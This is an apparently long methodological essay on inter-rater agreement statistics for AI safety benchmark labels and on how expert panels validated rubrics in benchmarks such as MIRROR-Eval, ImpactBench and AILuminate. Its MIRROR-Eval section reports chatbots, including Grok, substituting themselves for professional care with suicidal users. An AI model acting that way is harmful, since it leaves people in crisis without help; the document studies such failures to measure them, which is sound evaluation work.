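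AC1 is the work of the statistician Kilem Gwet. In the model behind it, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, sets out, a rater either knows the right label and gives it or doesn't know and tosses a fair coin. An agreement counts as chance only if at least one of the raters tossed. A tossed label matches the other rater's half the time, so expected agreement is half the probability that somebody tossed. Nobody can observe that probability. Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels divide evenly and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same, and so arrives at

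expected (AC1) = 2p(1 − p)

The reasoning is that random guesses would spread labels evenly, so a lopsided set suggests that the raters seldom guessed. For K labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the general formula as the sum of p(1 − p) over all labels, divided by K − 1.

Expected agreement is at most 1/K for AC1 and at least 1/K for Fleiss' kappa. On the same set of labels, Fleiss' kappa is therefore less than or equal to Brennan and Prediger's coefficient, which is less than or equal to AC1. The three coefficients are equal only when every label is equally common or when agreement is perfect.

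### Two tables with the same raw agreement

Suppose two raters label 100 responses from each of two models. About half of the first model's responses are unsafe, but few of the second model's are. The raters disagree on ten responses in each set.

| | Balanced | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "unsafe" | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
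| Both raters say "safe" | 45 | 88 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Agreement on "safe" | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the balanced set, each rater labels 50 responses unsafe. The expected agreement is then 0.50 under every definition of chance (slightly less for alpha), so the chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80.

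In the rare-harm set, each rater labels seven of the 100 responses unsafe. The agreement expected by chance for Cohen's kappa is therefore 0.07² + 0.93², or 0.870. The raters' observed agreement is 0.90, which exceeds chance by 0.030 out of a possible 0.130, so kappa is 0.23. If each rater had assigned seven "unsafe" labels at random, they would have disagreed on about 13 responses; they actually disagreed on 10. Fleiss' kappa is the same as Cohen's because both raters use the labels at the same rate. Krippendorff's alpha uses the pooled 200 labels, of which 14 are "unsafe" and 186 are "safe", and equals 1 − (199 × 10) / (14 × 186), or 0.24.

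Brennan and Prediger's coefficient stays the same because the rubric still has two labels. AC1 goes up. Its expected agreement is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.130, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.130) / 0.870, or 0.89. Kappa uses the same two numbers in reverse, with 0.870 as the expected agreement and 0.130 as the denominator. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain why in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, where they point out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters with the same rate would disagree. For the same observed agreement, kappa therefore falls as one label comes to dominate, while AC1 rises.

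The last two rows use no chance correction. If *a* is the number of responses that both raters call unsafe, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them does, then

agreement on "unsafe" = 2a / (2a + b + c)

In the rare-harm set, when one rater calls a response unsafe, the probability that the other rater also does is 4/14, or 0.29.

### The dispute over rare labels

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990 and called it a paradox. Many researchers have since treated it as a defect in kappa. Gwet gives an example in which two raters sorted 125 people into two categories. The raters agreed on 118 people, all in the same category, so raw agreement was 0.94, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive. Gwet's AC1 for the same table is 0.94.

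The example also supports the other side. One rater put two people in the rarer category and the other put five there, with no overlap. If that category had been "unsafe", the raters would not have agreed on any unsafe response.

Gwet makes a more general argument about raters' skill. If two raters each label 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe ones correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 90 responses in 100, whatever the proportion of unsafe responses. If 50 of the 100 are truly unsafe, both raters should label about 45 responses unsafe and about 45 safe. If only two are truly unsafe, the expected counts are about 2 and 88. These counts nearly match the two tables above. By Gwet's formula, kappa would be 0.81 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, although the raters are equally accurate in both. This is a reasonable objection to kappa if the coefficient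 is meant to describe the raters.

But the labels are less accurate when unsafe responses are rare. If only two of the 100 responses are unsafe, each rater marks about seven as unsafe, including five of the 98 safe ones. Roughly seven in ten "unsafe" labels are then wrong, and the benchmark would report an unsafe rate of 7% for a model whose true rate is 2%. The kappa of 0.23 is a good reason to distrust these labels, which a reader who saw only the AC1 of 0.89 would miss.

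Vach and Gerke object that AC1 can be high even when the raters' labels are unrelated. If two raters each labelled seven of 100 responses "unsafe" at random, their expected raw agreement would be 0.87, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.85. If their two sets of seven did not overlap, AC1 would still be 0.84. In Vach and Gerke's own example, two raters each use the same label 90% of the time and agree as little as those rates allow, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

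The two camps are partly answering different questions. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, distinguish agreement, which is absolute, from reliability, which is relative to how much the things being measured vary. A weighing scale that errs by half a kilogram can tell adults apart well but newborn babies badly. Kappa is a relative measure. When nearly all the responses in a set are safe, they vary little, so the same number of mistakes makes the raters worse at telling them apart.

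For safety labels, the reply to Feinstein and Cicchetti seems stronger, because benchmarks are usually built to find the rare label. Gwet's assumption that unsure raters choose labels at random is also doubtful here. Someone who has read 50 harmless responses and is unsure about the next will probably call it safe, and when two raters do this, AC1 counts most of the resulting agreement as knowledge rather than chance. Gwet shows that AC1 estimates "true" reliability with less bias than its rivals, but this is unsurprising because, as Vach and Gerke note, the true value is derived from the same model.

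AC1 has one practical advantage. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several kappas did when one label was rare. If the raters in the rare-harm set had both said "unsafe" on two of the ten responses they split on, one that only the first rater had called unsafe and one that only the second had, kappa would have doubled to 0.46, while AC1 would have gone from 0.89 to 0.91. A small set with two or three unsafe responses is not enough to estimate kappa precisely. However, AC1 also stays at 0.85 for random labels, which is a serious drawback.

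Kappa alone can't show that one pair of raters is better than another, or one rubric clearer, if the sets they labelled differ in the proportion of unsafe items, because kappa depends on that proportion. A team that relabels after its model has become safer should expect kappa to fall even if the raters work just as well as before.

Kappa also has two degenerate cases. If only one rater calls every response safe, raw agreement and Cohen's expected agreement both equal the share of responses that the other rater calls safe, so kappa is exactly 0. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, where one annotator used only the dominant label in some subsets. The paper attributes the low kappas to the prevalence paradox and treats high raw agreement and AC1 as signs of strong reliability. But the zero was informative, because an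 annotator who never uses a label can't agree with anybody about when it applies. If both raters call every response safe, expected agreement is 1 and kappa is 0 divided by 0. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines anti-Blackness in AI safety research, reports raw agreement and AC1 for a group of papers where one label applied by design and kappa was undefined. Perfect agreement on such a set doesn't show whether raters would recognise the missing category.

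### Reporting the counts

No single coefficient covers all this, so the most useful thing a team can publish is the table of counts. With two raters and two labels, the table has four cells, and a reader can calculate any of the coefficients from it. De Vet and colleagues also consider the full table the best information, and where a summary is needed, they prefer reporting agreement on each category separately. They trace the idea of measuring agreement by category to 1945, and Cicchetti and Feinstein later revived it.

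De Vet and colleagues show the value of reporting agreement separately for each category, using constructed counts modelled on a real study in which two rheumatologists looked for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. In one version the doctors know which X-ray came first, and in the other they don't. They agree on 38 pairs either way, but kappa is 0.45 when they know the order and 0.63 when they don't. The category figures explain the difference. When the doctors know the order, they see progression in 80% of pairs and agree well on its presence (0.89) but poorly on its absence (0.56). When they don't, they see progression in 37% of pairs, and agreement is 0.76 on its presence and 0.86 on its absence. Which set of readings is preferable depends on which mistake matters more, so kappa can't be used to choose between them.

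The table also shows whether the disagreements run in one direction. Suppose the first rater alone had called all ten disputed responses in the rare-harm set unsafe. The first rater would then report 12 unsafe responses and the second 2. Raw agreement would remain 0.90 and agreement on "unsafe" would remain 0.29, but Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.26. This is the second of Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradoxes. A team that saw only kappa would not know that one rater had labelled six times as many responses unsafe as the other.

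A coefficient is useful alongside the counts, particularly when several raters or many labels make the full table unwieldy. Reporting two coefficients with different baselines, such as alpha and AC1, shows readers how much the result depends on the definition of chance agreement. Some recent papers do something similar. For example, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges and raw agreement, because safety labels are often imbalanced. This is better than reporting one number, but it omits the agreement on "unsafe". Without that figure, a reader who sees high raw agreement and a low kappa can't tell whether the raters failed to identify unsafe items consistently or had very few to label.

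### Missing labels and ordered categories

In practice, raters drop out, skip responses or share the work, so some responses have more labels than others. Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters throughout, and Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every response. Krippendorff's alpha uses whatever pairs of labels exist for each response. It weights responses by their number of labels, so a response with four labels counts twice as much as one with two. A response with a single label is excluded because there is no other label to compare it with.

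| Coefficient | Raters | Missing labels | Ordered categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | two | no | weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | any number | no | no |
| Brennan–Prediger | two in its original form | no | no |
| Gwet's AC1 | any number | yes | as AC2 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | any number | yes | yes |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls Krippendorff's alpha the default for messy data from many annotators, mainly because it allows missing ratings. The chapter's comparison omits Gwet's AC1, which James lists as also allowing them.

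Many rubrics use ordered labels, as AIR 2024 does with harmful compliance, ambiguous answers and refusals. An unweighted coefficient counts a disagreement between "ambiguous" and "refusal" as heavily as one between "harmful" and "refusal". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the labels are close. On a three-point scale, labels one step apart get half credit with linear weights and three-quarters with quadratic weights, while labels two steps apart get none. Alpha accounts for order by using squared distances between labels instead of a count of disagreements, and AC2 adds weights to AC1.

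Whether ratings are treated as ordered or unordered can matter more than the choice between kappa and alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people read 40 newspaper articles and rated how each portrayed an election challenger, on four steps from sure loser to likely winner. They supplied 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha is 0.76 if the ratings are treated as ordered but 0.48 if they are treated as unordered, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring steps. The ordered figure is appropriate if neighbouring steps are close in meaning, but in a safety rubric they may not be. If "unsafe, minor" and "safe, borderline" are neighbours, a one-step difference changes whether the response counts as a failure, and the team should also calculate agreement on the two-way split that it publishes.

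### Numerical ratings and the intraclass correlation

When raters give numbers, such as a harm score from 1 to 7, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences in severity between raters and from whatever is left over, such as a rater's idiosyncratic view of one response. The forms of the ICC differ in which of these count as error. Writing R for the variance between responses, S for the variance in raters' severity and E for the remainder:

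ICC(2,1) = R / (R + S + E)

ICC(2,k) = R / (R + (S + E) / k)

ICC(3,1) = R / (R + E)

The first number in the brackets is 2 if the raters are treated as representing a larger population of possible raters, and 3 if they are treated as the only raters of interest. The second number is 1 if the coefficient describes one rater's score, and k if it describes the mean of k raters' scores. ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) measure absolute agreement, so a rater who is always harsher lowers them. ICC(3,1) measures only consistency, because its formula omits S.

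Suppose one rater gives five responses harm scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores each response two points higher. Then R is 2.5, S is 2 and E is 0, so ICC(3,1) is 1.00, ICC(2,1) is 0.56 and ICC(2,2), for the average of both raters, is 0.71. If the rubric counts a score of 4 or more as harmful, the first rater finds two harmful responses and the second finds four.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between these ratings is also 1.00, although the raters never gave the same score. Correlation measures whether one set of scores rises in a straight line with the other, so it isn't affected by a constant gap between the raters or by one rater's scores being more spread out. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that raters agree on labels. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had two annotators assess legal reasoning extracted from court judgments, shows a milder case. On one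 of its rating scales, the correlation was 0.63, but weighted kappa was 0.40 with linear weights and 0.48 with quadratic weights. Cronbach's alpha, which shares only a name with Krippendorff's alpha, has the same weakness. Hayes and Krippendorff reject it as a measure of agreement because it reflects how consistently raters order the responses, however far apart their scores are.

Consistency is enough when the same two raters score every model and the benchmark publishes only a ranking by mean score, because a constant difference in severity shifts every model's mean by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The difference matters when different raters score different models, the rubric has a fixed cut-off, or somebody quotes the score itself.

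A more serious mistake is to report the reliability of an average when the benchmark uses single ratings. If ICC(2,1) is 0.50 for one rater, ICC(2,5) is 0.83 for the mean of five. A team might have five people rate a trial sample, report 0.83, and then have one person rate everything else, but those single ratings would have a reliability of 0.50. If a paper reports "ICC = 0.83" without naming the form, readers can't tell whether the figure applies to one rater or to an average.

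### Where the cut-offs come from

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, found that papers often report an agreement value without interpreting it. Those that do usually borrow a verbal scale, most often that of Landis and Koch (1977), who wanted consistent wording for a worked example about neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis. They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and higher values almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide.

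Cicchetti's scale comes from clinical psychology. Cicchetti and Sara Sparrow developed it in 1981 to judge items in measures of everyday functioning, and Cicchetti restated it in 1994 for psychological tests generally. Agreement below 0.40 is poor, from 0.40 fair, from 0.60 good, and from 0.75 excellent. Polit, Beck and Owen later used the same fair, good and excellent bands for k\*.

Krippendorff's minimums are much stricter. They come from a late-1960s study of television content, in which the researchers relied on a variable only if its reliability was above 0.80 and drew only tentative conclusions if it was between 0.67 and 0.80. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, the manual for the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, now lists 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 as the lowest values a researcher might accept. Medical researchers also have a strict scale, which van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021) used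 for agreement between hospital physicians. On that scale, 0.40 to 0.59 is weak and 0.60 to 0.79 is only moderate.

| Value | Landis and Koch | Cicchetti | Van Doorn and colleagues | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | moderate | fair | weak | too low |
| 0.65 | substantial | good | moderate | too low |
| 0.78 | substantial | excellent | moderate | tentative conclusions only |
| 0.85 | almost perfect | excellent | strong | acceptable |

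A value of 0.65 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch but inadequate to Krippendorff. Landis and Koch's terms describe how far agreement exceeds chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider it irrelevant whether raters beat chance, because people who draw conclusions from data need to know how far it falls short of perfect reliability and whether they can tolerate the shortfall. That seems the better test for a benchmark, but the acceptable shortfall can't be the same for every use. Labels that are good enough to separate a model that fails half the items from one that fails a tenth may be useless for ranking two models three points apart.

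The scales are also specific to particular coefficients. Landis and Koch wrote theirs for kappa, but *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applied their terms to AC1, and many others followed. Vach and Gerke oppose this, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review for radiologists. The rare-harm table shows the problem, since its agreement is "fair" by kappa (0.23) but "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.89). Even the two raters who scattered their seven "unsafe" labels at random would have an AC1 of 0.85, which also counts as "almost perfect".

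### Agreement after the raters have talked

All of these coefficients assume that the raters worked alone. Teams often have raters discuss the responses they disagreed on and settle on one label for each, which is a sensible way to produce reference labels. But if the raters in the rare-harm set resolve their ten disagreements this way, their labels will match on all 100 responses and every coefficient will be 1.00, which reflects only their agreement after discussion.

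Discussion during labelling can raise agreement without making the labels easier to reproduce. If two raters talk after the first 50 responses and decide that a warning at the end makes a response safe, they will agree more often on the next 50. But a third person who has only the rubric won't reproduce their labels, because the rubric doesn't contain that rule. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff lists such discussions, undocumented training and the recruitment of close acquaintances among the practices that make agreement deceptively high. The remedy is to add the new rule to the rubric and have raters who were not part of the conversation apply it to fresh responses.

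Teams that want both a reliability figure and settled labels can calculate the coefficient before the raters discuss their disagreements. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports its two annotators' agreement from before they resolved their differences. This figure describes the individual raters' labels, and the negotiated labels may well be better. To measure how reliable the negotiated labels are, a second pair of raters would have to label the same responses and hold their own discussion, and the team could then compare the two pairs' final labels.

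## Expert panels in published behaviour benchmarks

Few developers of behaviour benchmarks publish their panel's votes, and such figures are rare, if they exist at all, for benchmarks of flattery, deception or manipulation. One of the clearest examples is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which reports content validity indices for the rubric of MIRROR-Eval, a benchmark for crisis conversations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings but no indices for a much larger benchmark of how chatbots affect their users. *NICE* (2026) describes a panel for a benchmark of social intelligence. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues,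 2026) presents a questionnaire for users rather than a benchmark, but describes its panel unusually well.

| Instrument | Experts | What they rated | Scale | Result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR-Eval | 6, none an author | 24 rubric definitions | agree or disagree | average approval of 0.90 to 0.95 | authors updated the rubric |
| ImpactBench, internal review | 10 | scenarios for 85 of 809 metrics | 1 to 4 | mean quality 2.97 | ratings informed the design |
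| ImpactBench, external review | 19 | 18 metrics and 162 conversations | relevance, up to 4 | mean relevance 3.42 | authors refined definitions and examples |
| NICE | 10 | a revised pool of items | five points | 137 items in the final benchmark | team revised or replaced weak items |
| Value-alignment questionnaire | 7 | 274 statements | 1 to 4 | 106 statements kept | authors used the experts' ideas for test scenarios |

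### Agreement with definitions in MIRROR-Eval

MIRROR-Eval tests how chatbots respond to people who are considering or planning suicide. A language model plays one of six users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Liao and colleagues collected 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, with companion apps such as Replika and general chatbots such as GPT-5.5. A second language model, GPT-5.4, applied the benchmark's rubric. It placed the user's risk on one of five levels, decided whether the chatbot had recognised, partly recognised or missed that risk, and checked for nine harmful and seven protective behaviours.

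The six experts voted on each of the 24 definitions. The acknowledgements name five of them: a counselling psychologist, someone who works at a Singaporean office for healthcare transformation, and three members of the AI ethics chapter of the Singapore Computer Society. The sixth preferred to stay anonymous. These affiliations suggest that the panel knew at least as much about AI governance as about suicide, although affiliations don't always show relevant experience.

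Liao and colleagues publish only averages, the lowest scores and the number of definitions that reached an I-CVI of 0.80. With six voters, however, only one total fits each average, so a reader can reconstruct the votes:

| Part of the rubric | Definitions | Votes in favour | S-CVI/Ave | S-CVI/UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's level of risk | 5 | 27 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot's recognition of risk | 3 | 17 of 18 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
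| Chatbot's behaviour | 16 | 91 of 96 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

All three parts meet the usual standard for average approval, but none reaches the 0.80 that researchers commonly want for unanimous approval. This shortfall isn't serious, because the experts were unanimous on 17 of the 24 definitions (71%), close to what one would expect from six people who each approve a good definition 95% of the time.

Two definitions received only four votes. One was "early signs", level two of the five risk levels. Liao and colleagues attribute the split to a real ambiguity between ordinary distress and an early warning. This ambiguity probably has little effect on the results, because the simulated users are already past that level.

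The other is "substituting professional care". Among companion apps, this behaviour rose from 2.02 instances per conversation when users were thinking about suicide to 5.77 when they were planning it, the largest rise for any single behaviour. At the planning stage, it made up about 30% of all the harmful behaviour that GPT-5.4 identified in these apps. The published definition covers a chatbot that claims to replace professional care or actively discourages the user from seeking help, but not one that merely fails to mention help. In one example, the chatbot Grok told the widow that it wouldn't tell her to see a doctor "right now" and would just sit and listen. GPT-5.4 classified this as substituting professional care, but another rater might have classified it as tact or as a failure to refer her. Liao and colleagues updated the rubric after hearing from the experts, but they don't report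 a second vote, so readers can't tell whether the two dissenters would accept the new wording.

The votes also cover only the definitions. An expert can agree with a description of "shame and stigma induction" without believing that the six simulated users would ever provoke it, or that they represent the people who turn to chatbots in a crisis. Practitioners from Singapore's suicide-prevention and mental health services reviewed the users' profiles and prompts, but the paper gives no ratings from them. The voting form, as Liao and colleagues describe it, also has no question about whether the list of 16 behaviours is complete.

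The paper calls this exercise "human annotation validation", which could mislead readers because the experts validated the annotation instructions, not the labels. GPT-5.4 labelled about 19,200 chatbot replies, and neither the paper nor its appendices report a comparison with human labels. This omission matters most for the safest chatbots. A conversation counts as harmful if even one of its 20 replies is labelled harmful. If GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies, and its errors were independent, 46% of conversations with no harmful replies would count as harmful. The published rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are 47% and 48%.

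The contrast between companion apps and general chatbots is much harder to dismiss, since the apps averaged 15.1 harmful labels per conversation and the general chatbots 5.0. But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge model may have biases related to its provider, and OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. They also acknowledge that harm may appear to rise at the planning stage partly because the judge reacts to more explicit language. Human labels on a few dozen conversations from each stage would help to resolve this.

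### How much of ImpactBench the experts saw

ImpactBench has 809 "metrics", each a single criterion such as whether the chatbot encourages the user to spend time with other people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took them from 26 sources, including VERA-MH, a test of responses to suicide risk. For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios and then adapted each one for a teenager and an adult. Another model played the user for up to six turns, and a third classified whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 scored conversations.

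Three of the ten chatbots also helped produce the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics, Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations. This doesn't prove favouritism, but it makes the human reviews more important, because people were the only reviewers not also being tested.

In the first of those reviews, internal experts checked drafted metrics for clarity and fidelity to their sources, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they reviewed every metric or only a sample. In the review of scenarios, ten internal experts supplied 87 ratings for 85 metrics, so almost every metric was rated only once. They gave 66 scenarios a score of 3 or 4 and rated the other 21, about a quarter, "weak" or "poor". Under the review's rubric, those lower ratings mean that the scenario gave the chatbot at best an unclear chance to show the behaviour. If the sample is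 typical, several hundred of the benchmark's 2,427 basic scenarios have the same fault.

The 19 external experts came from psychology, communication, organisational behaviour and related fields. They read nine conversations for each of 18 metrics and gave 297 pass-or-fail ratings. That total sounds substantial, but 171 of the ratings went to just four metrics, which had four or five reviewers each, and the remaining 14 metrics had one reviewer apiece. As shares of the whole benchmark:

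- internal experts reviewed scenarios for 10.5% of the metrics;
- external experts reviewed 2.2%;
- more than one external expert reviewed 0.5%.

The external experts read 162 conversations, equal to about 0.3% of the number in the main results, and at least some of those conversations came from an earlier set of chatbots. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that the review does not validate all 809 metrics.

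Most panels rate only relevance, but the experts in this small external review also judged separately whether the conversations tested each metric properly. Relevance averaged 3.42 out of 4. Of the 33 assessments of the conversations, 20 were favourable, ten were unsure and three were negative. If the panel had rated relevance alone, it would have reported a success and missed these doubts.

In their comments, the reviewers asked whether "real-world" social connection includes friends someone meets online, and whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. They also wanted a clearer line between supporting a learner's reasoning and giving step-by-step instructions. On that last metric, five reviewers who chose between pass, borderline and fail reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.12, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 on the other three metrics that had several reviewers. With nine conversations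 per metric, none of these figures is precise, but 0.12 is low enough to suggest that the reviewers were applying different definitions.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also compared the automated judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of the human reviewers. They matched in 83.3% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.667). A majority verdict requires several reviewers, so the comparison appears to rest on the 36 conversations from those four metrics, which would mean 30 agreements. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. In a separate check, internal experts reviewed 87 of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 70, disagreed with six and were unsure about 11. These experts were shown each verdict and asked whether it was correct, and people are more likely to accept an answer they are given than to reach it on their own.

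The judge also gave inconsistent labels to 42 of 240 conversations when it labelled each one three times. Fleiss' kappa across the three runs was 0.731, and agreement was higher for harmful behaviours (0.815) than for helpful ones (0.653). Some of the judge's disagreement with people may therefore be random variation. The developers could reduce this by running the judge several times and using the majority label, but that wouldn't correct a consistent misreading of the metric.

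The scores revealed a problem that the reviews might have missed. One of the 26 sources concerns chatbots that intrude on a user's planning, and it has seven metrics for harmful behaviour. All ten chatbots failed all seven in every conversation, for a total of 420 failures. Either the chatbots share a severe weakness or the metrics are impossible to pass, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want the rubric and the judgements audited before anyone blames the chatbots. If they had picked the 18 metrics for external review at random, the chance of including any of these seven would have been about 15%. A team that can review only a small part of its benchmark should therefore include some items that every model passes or every model fails.

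### Physicians as authors and committees as panels

Experts can also write the criteria themselves instead of rating criteria written by others. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations. Relevance is less of a concern than with criteria written by engineers, since physicians are unlikely to write criteria they consider irrelevant. But authors are poor judges of what they have left out, and one physician may consider another's criterion optional. Agreement among other physicians is better evidence for a criterion than its author's qualifications.

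The physicians approved only the original HealthBench. ImpactBench includes 20 metrics adapted from it, but a language model drafted ImpactBench's metrics from the sources, and other models created new scenarios and scored them. A reader who sees "HealthBench" in the ImpactBench results might wrongly assume that physicians approved what was tested.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, started with a list of hazards and developed it through a working group. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe four weekly meetings that typically drew more than 100 participants. They also thank outside bodies for feedback, including the child-protection organisation Thorn, the Human Trafficking Foundation and Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The resulting taxonomy has 13 hazard categories, with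 definitions and subcategories.

This kind of taxonomy makes gaps in coverage easy to see. Version 0.5 had 43,090 test items, all generated from templates, but they covered only seven of the 13 categories. Vidgen and colleagues state this on the first page and warn against using the preliminary version to assess any system's safety.

The next version, released by MLCommons as AILuminate, has 12 categories. Three cover violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes. The other nine are child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, sexual content, privacy violations, intellectual property violations, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes an assessment standard that combines this taxonomy with criteria for judging responses. When MLCommons (2025) announced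 an expansion in May 2025, the benchmark still had 12 categories and 24,000 prompts, but the consortium had begun trials in Chinese and was planning a Hindi version. The AI Alliance quotes MLCommons' description of a later version, 1.1, as the work of AI companies, academics and civil society.

Wide participation helps in defining a domain, because more than 100 people from different fields are less likely than six to forget a hazard. But attendance at meetings doesn't show how many participants thought the definition of hate was clear, or whether those who know most about suicide objected to that category and were overruled. The expansion into new languages also reopens the question of coverage. Version 0.5 was meant for adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and experts who found its categories complete for that purpose did not necessarily consider them complete for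 a Hindi benchmark. A small panel in each new country could vote on the existing definitions and suggest what is missing, which would take little effort compared with producing 24,000 prompts.

MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's prompts private so that developers can't train their models on them. Vidgen and colleagues recognised in advance that hidden tests are harder to game but also harder to trust. An outside panel could review a sample of the private prompts in confidence and publish only its ratings.

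### Describing the experts and using their suggestions

Hegemann and colleagues wanted to measure whether users feel that an AI system shares their values. They gathered statements such as "[This system/agent] understands my needs" and recruited seven experts, each with at least one peer-reviewed publication on value alignment or on developing scales. All seven came from the researchers' professional network and were unpaid. A table lists each expert's gender, age, position, degree and self-rated expertise in both subjects.

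The table gives more information than the usual phrase "seven domain experts". Three of the seven rated themselves as experts in both subjects, two in only one, and two in neither. Four were doctoral researchers and only one held a faculty post. A sceptical reader might conclude from these details that the panel was rather junior and close to the authors, but could not have done so if the authors had left them out. A benchmark team could produce such a table in an afternoon. For a benchmark on crisis conversations, the table might list years of clinical work instead of academic position and note which panellists had been through a crisis themselves.

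Hegemann and colleagues set a lenient threshold, keeping any statement with a mean relevance above 2.5 on the four-point scale. A statement rated 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 would pass, although four of the seven experts considered it at best somewhat relevant. Lynn's minimum of 0.78 would require six of the seven to rate it 3 or 4. The leniency did less harm here than it would in most benchmarks, because about 600 users then responded to the 106 remaining statements, and their answers helped to cut the questionnaire to 13. A benchmark team usually has no second filter, so every item its panel approves counts towards the score.

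Hegemann and colleagues ended by asking the experts whether any aspect of value alignment was missing and which situations a study should cover. These questions may have been the most useful part of the exercise. One expert suggested varying whether the system has a body, how much it does on its own, how long the relationship lasts and how many people it has to satisfy. The researchers then chose six scenarios to cover that range, including a self-driving car, a travel assistant that only makes recommendations, and a care robot that enforces a purchaser's health goals against the wishes of the person it looks after.

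*NICE* used different criteria, with ten evaluators rating each item on measurement validity, reliability and neutrality. The neutrality rating is well worth copying because it covers whether an item depends on unsupported value assumptions. An item in a flattery benchmark, for example, might assume that bluntness is always a virtue. Reliability is a stranger criterion for evaluators to rate, because it included both whether the wording was clear, which an expert can judge by reading, and whether the correct ranking of responses was stable. Testing stability requires several people to rank the responses independently.

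### Language models as panel members

Recruiting experts is slow, and language models can rate hundreds of items in minutes. *Are LLMs better expert judges?* tested eleven models by giving each the same rating task repeatedly and treating its answers as a panel. The researchers compared these panels with psychology students and academic experts, and included control items that did not belong to the construct. For several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ratings agreed almost perfectly across repeated runs and identified the irrelevant items more accurately than the human panels did.

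The accuracy is impressive, but the agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Repeated calls to one model are not independent, because they share the same training and misunderstandings and differ mostly through randomness in how the model generates text. Suppose each of six human experts has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad item. If their mistakes are independent, at least five of them will approve it about once in 18,000 times. If a model wrongly approves 10% of bad items and gives the same answer on every call, six calls will unanimously approve one bad item in ten, with an I-CVI of 1.00, and will catch no more errors than a single call would.

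Human experts can share mistakes too, though recruiting them from different fields reduces the problem. Developers could combine models from different companies, but models that learned from much the same text may still make many of the same errors. The study treated individual model instances as separate judges, and they agreed closely and identified every control item. This is further evidence that they were accurate on those items, but it doesn't show that their errors were independent.

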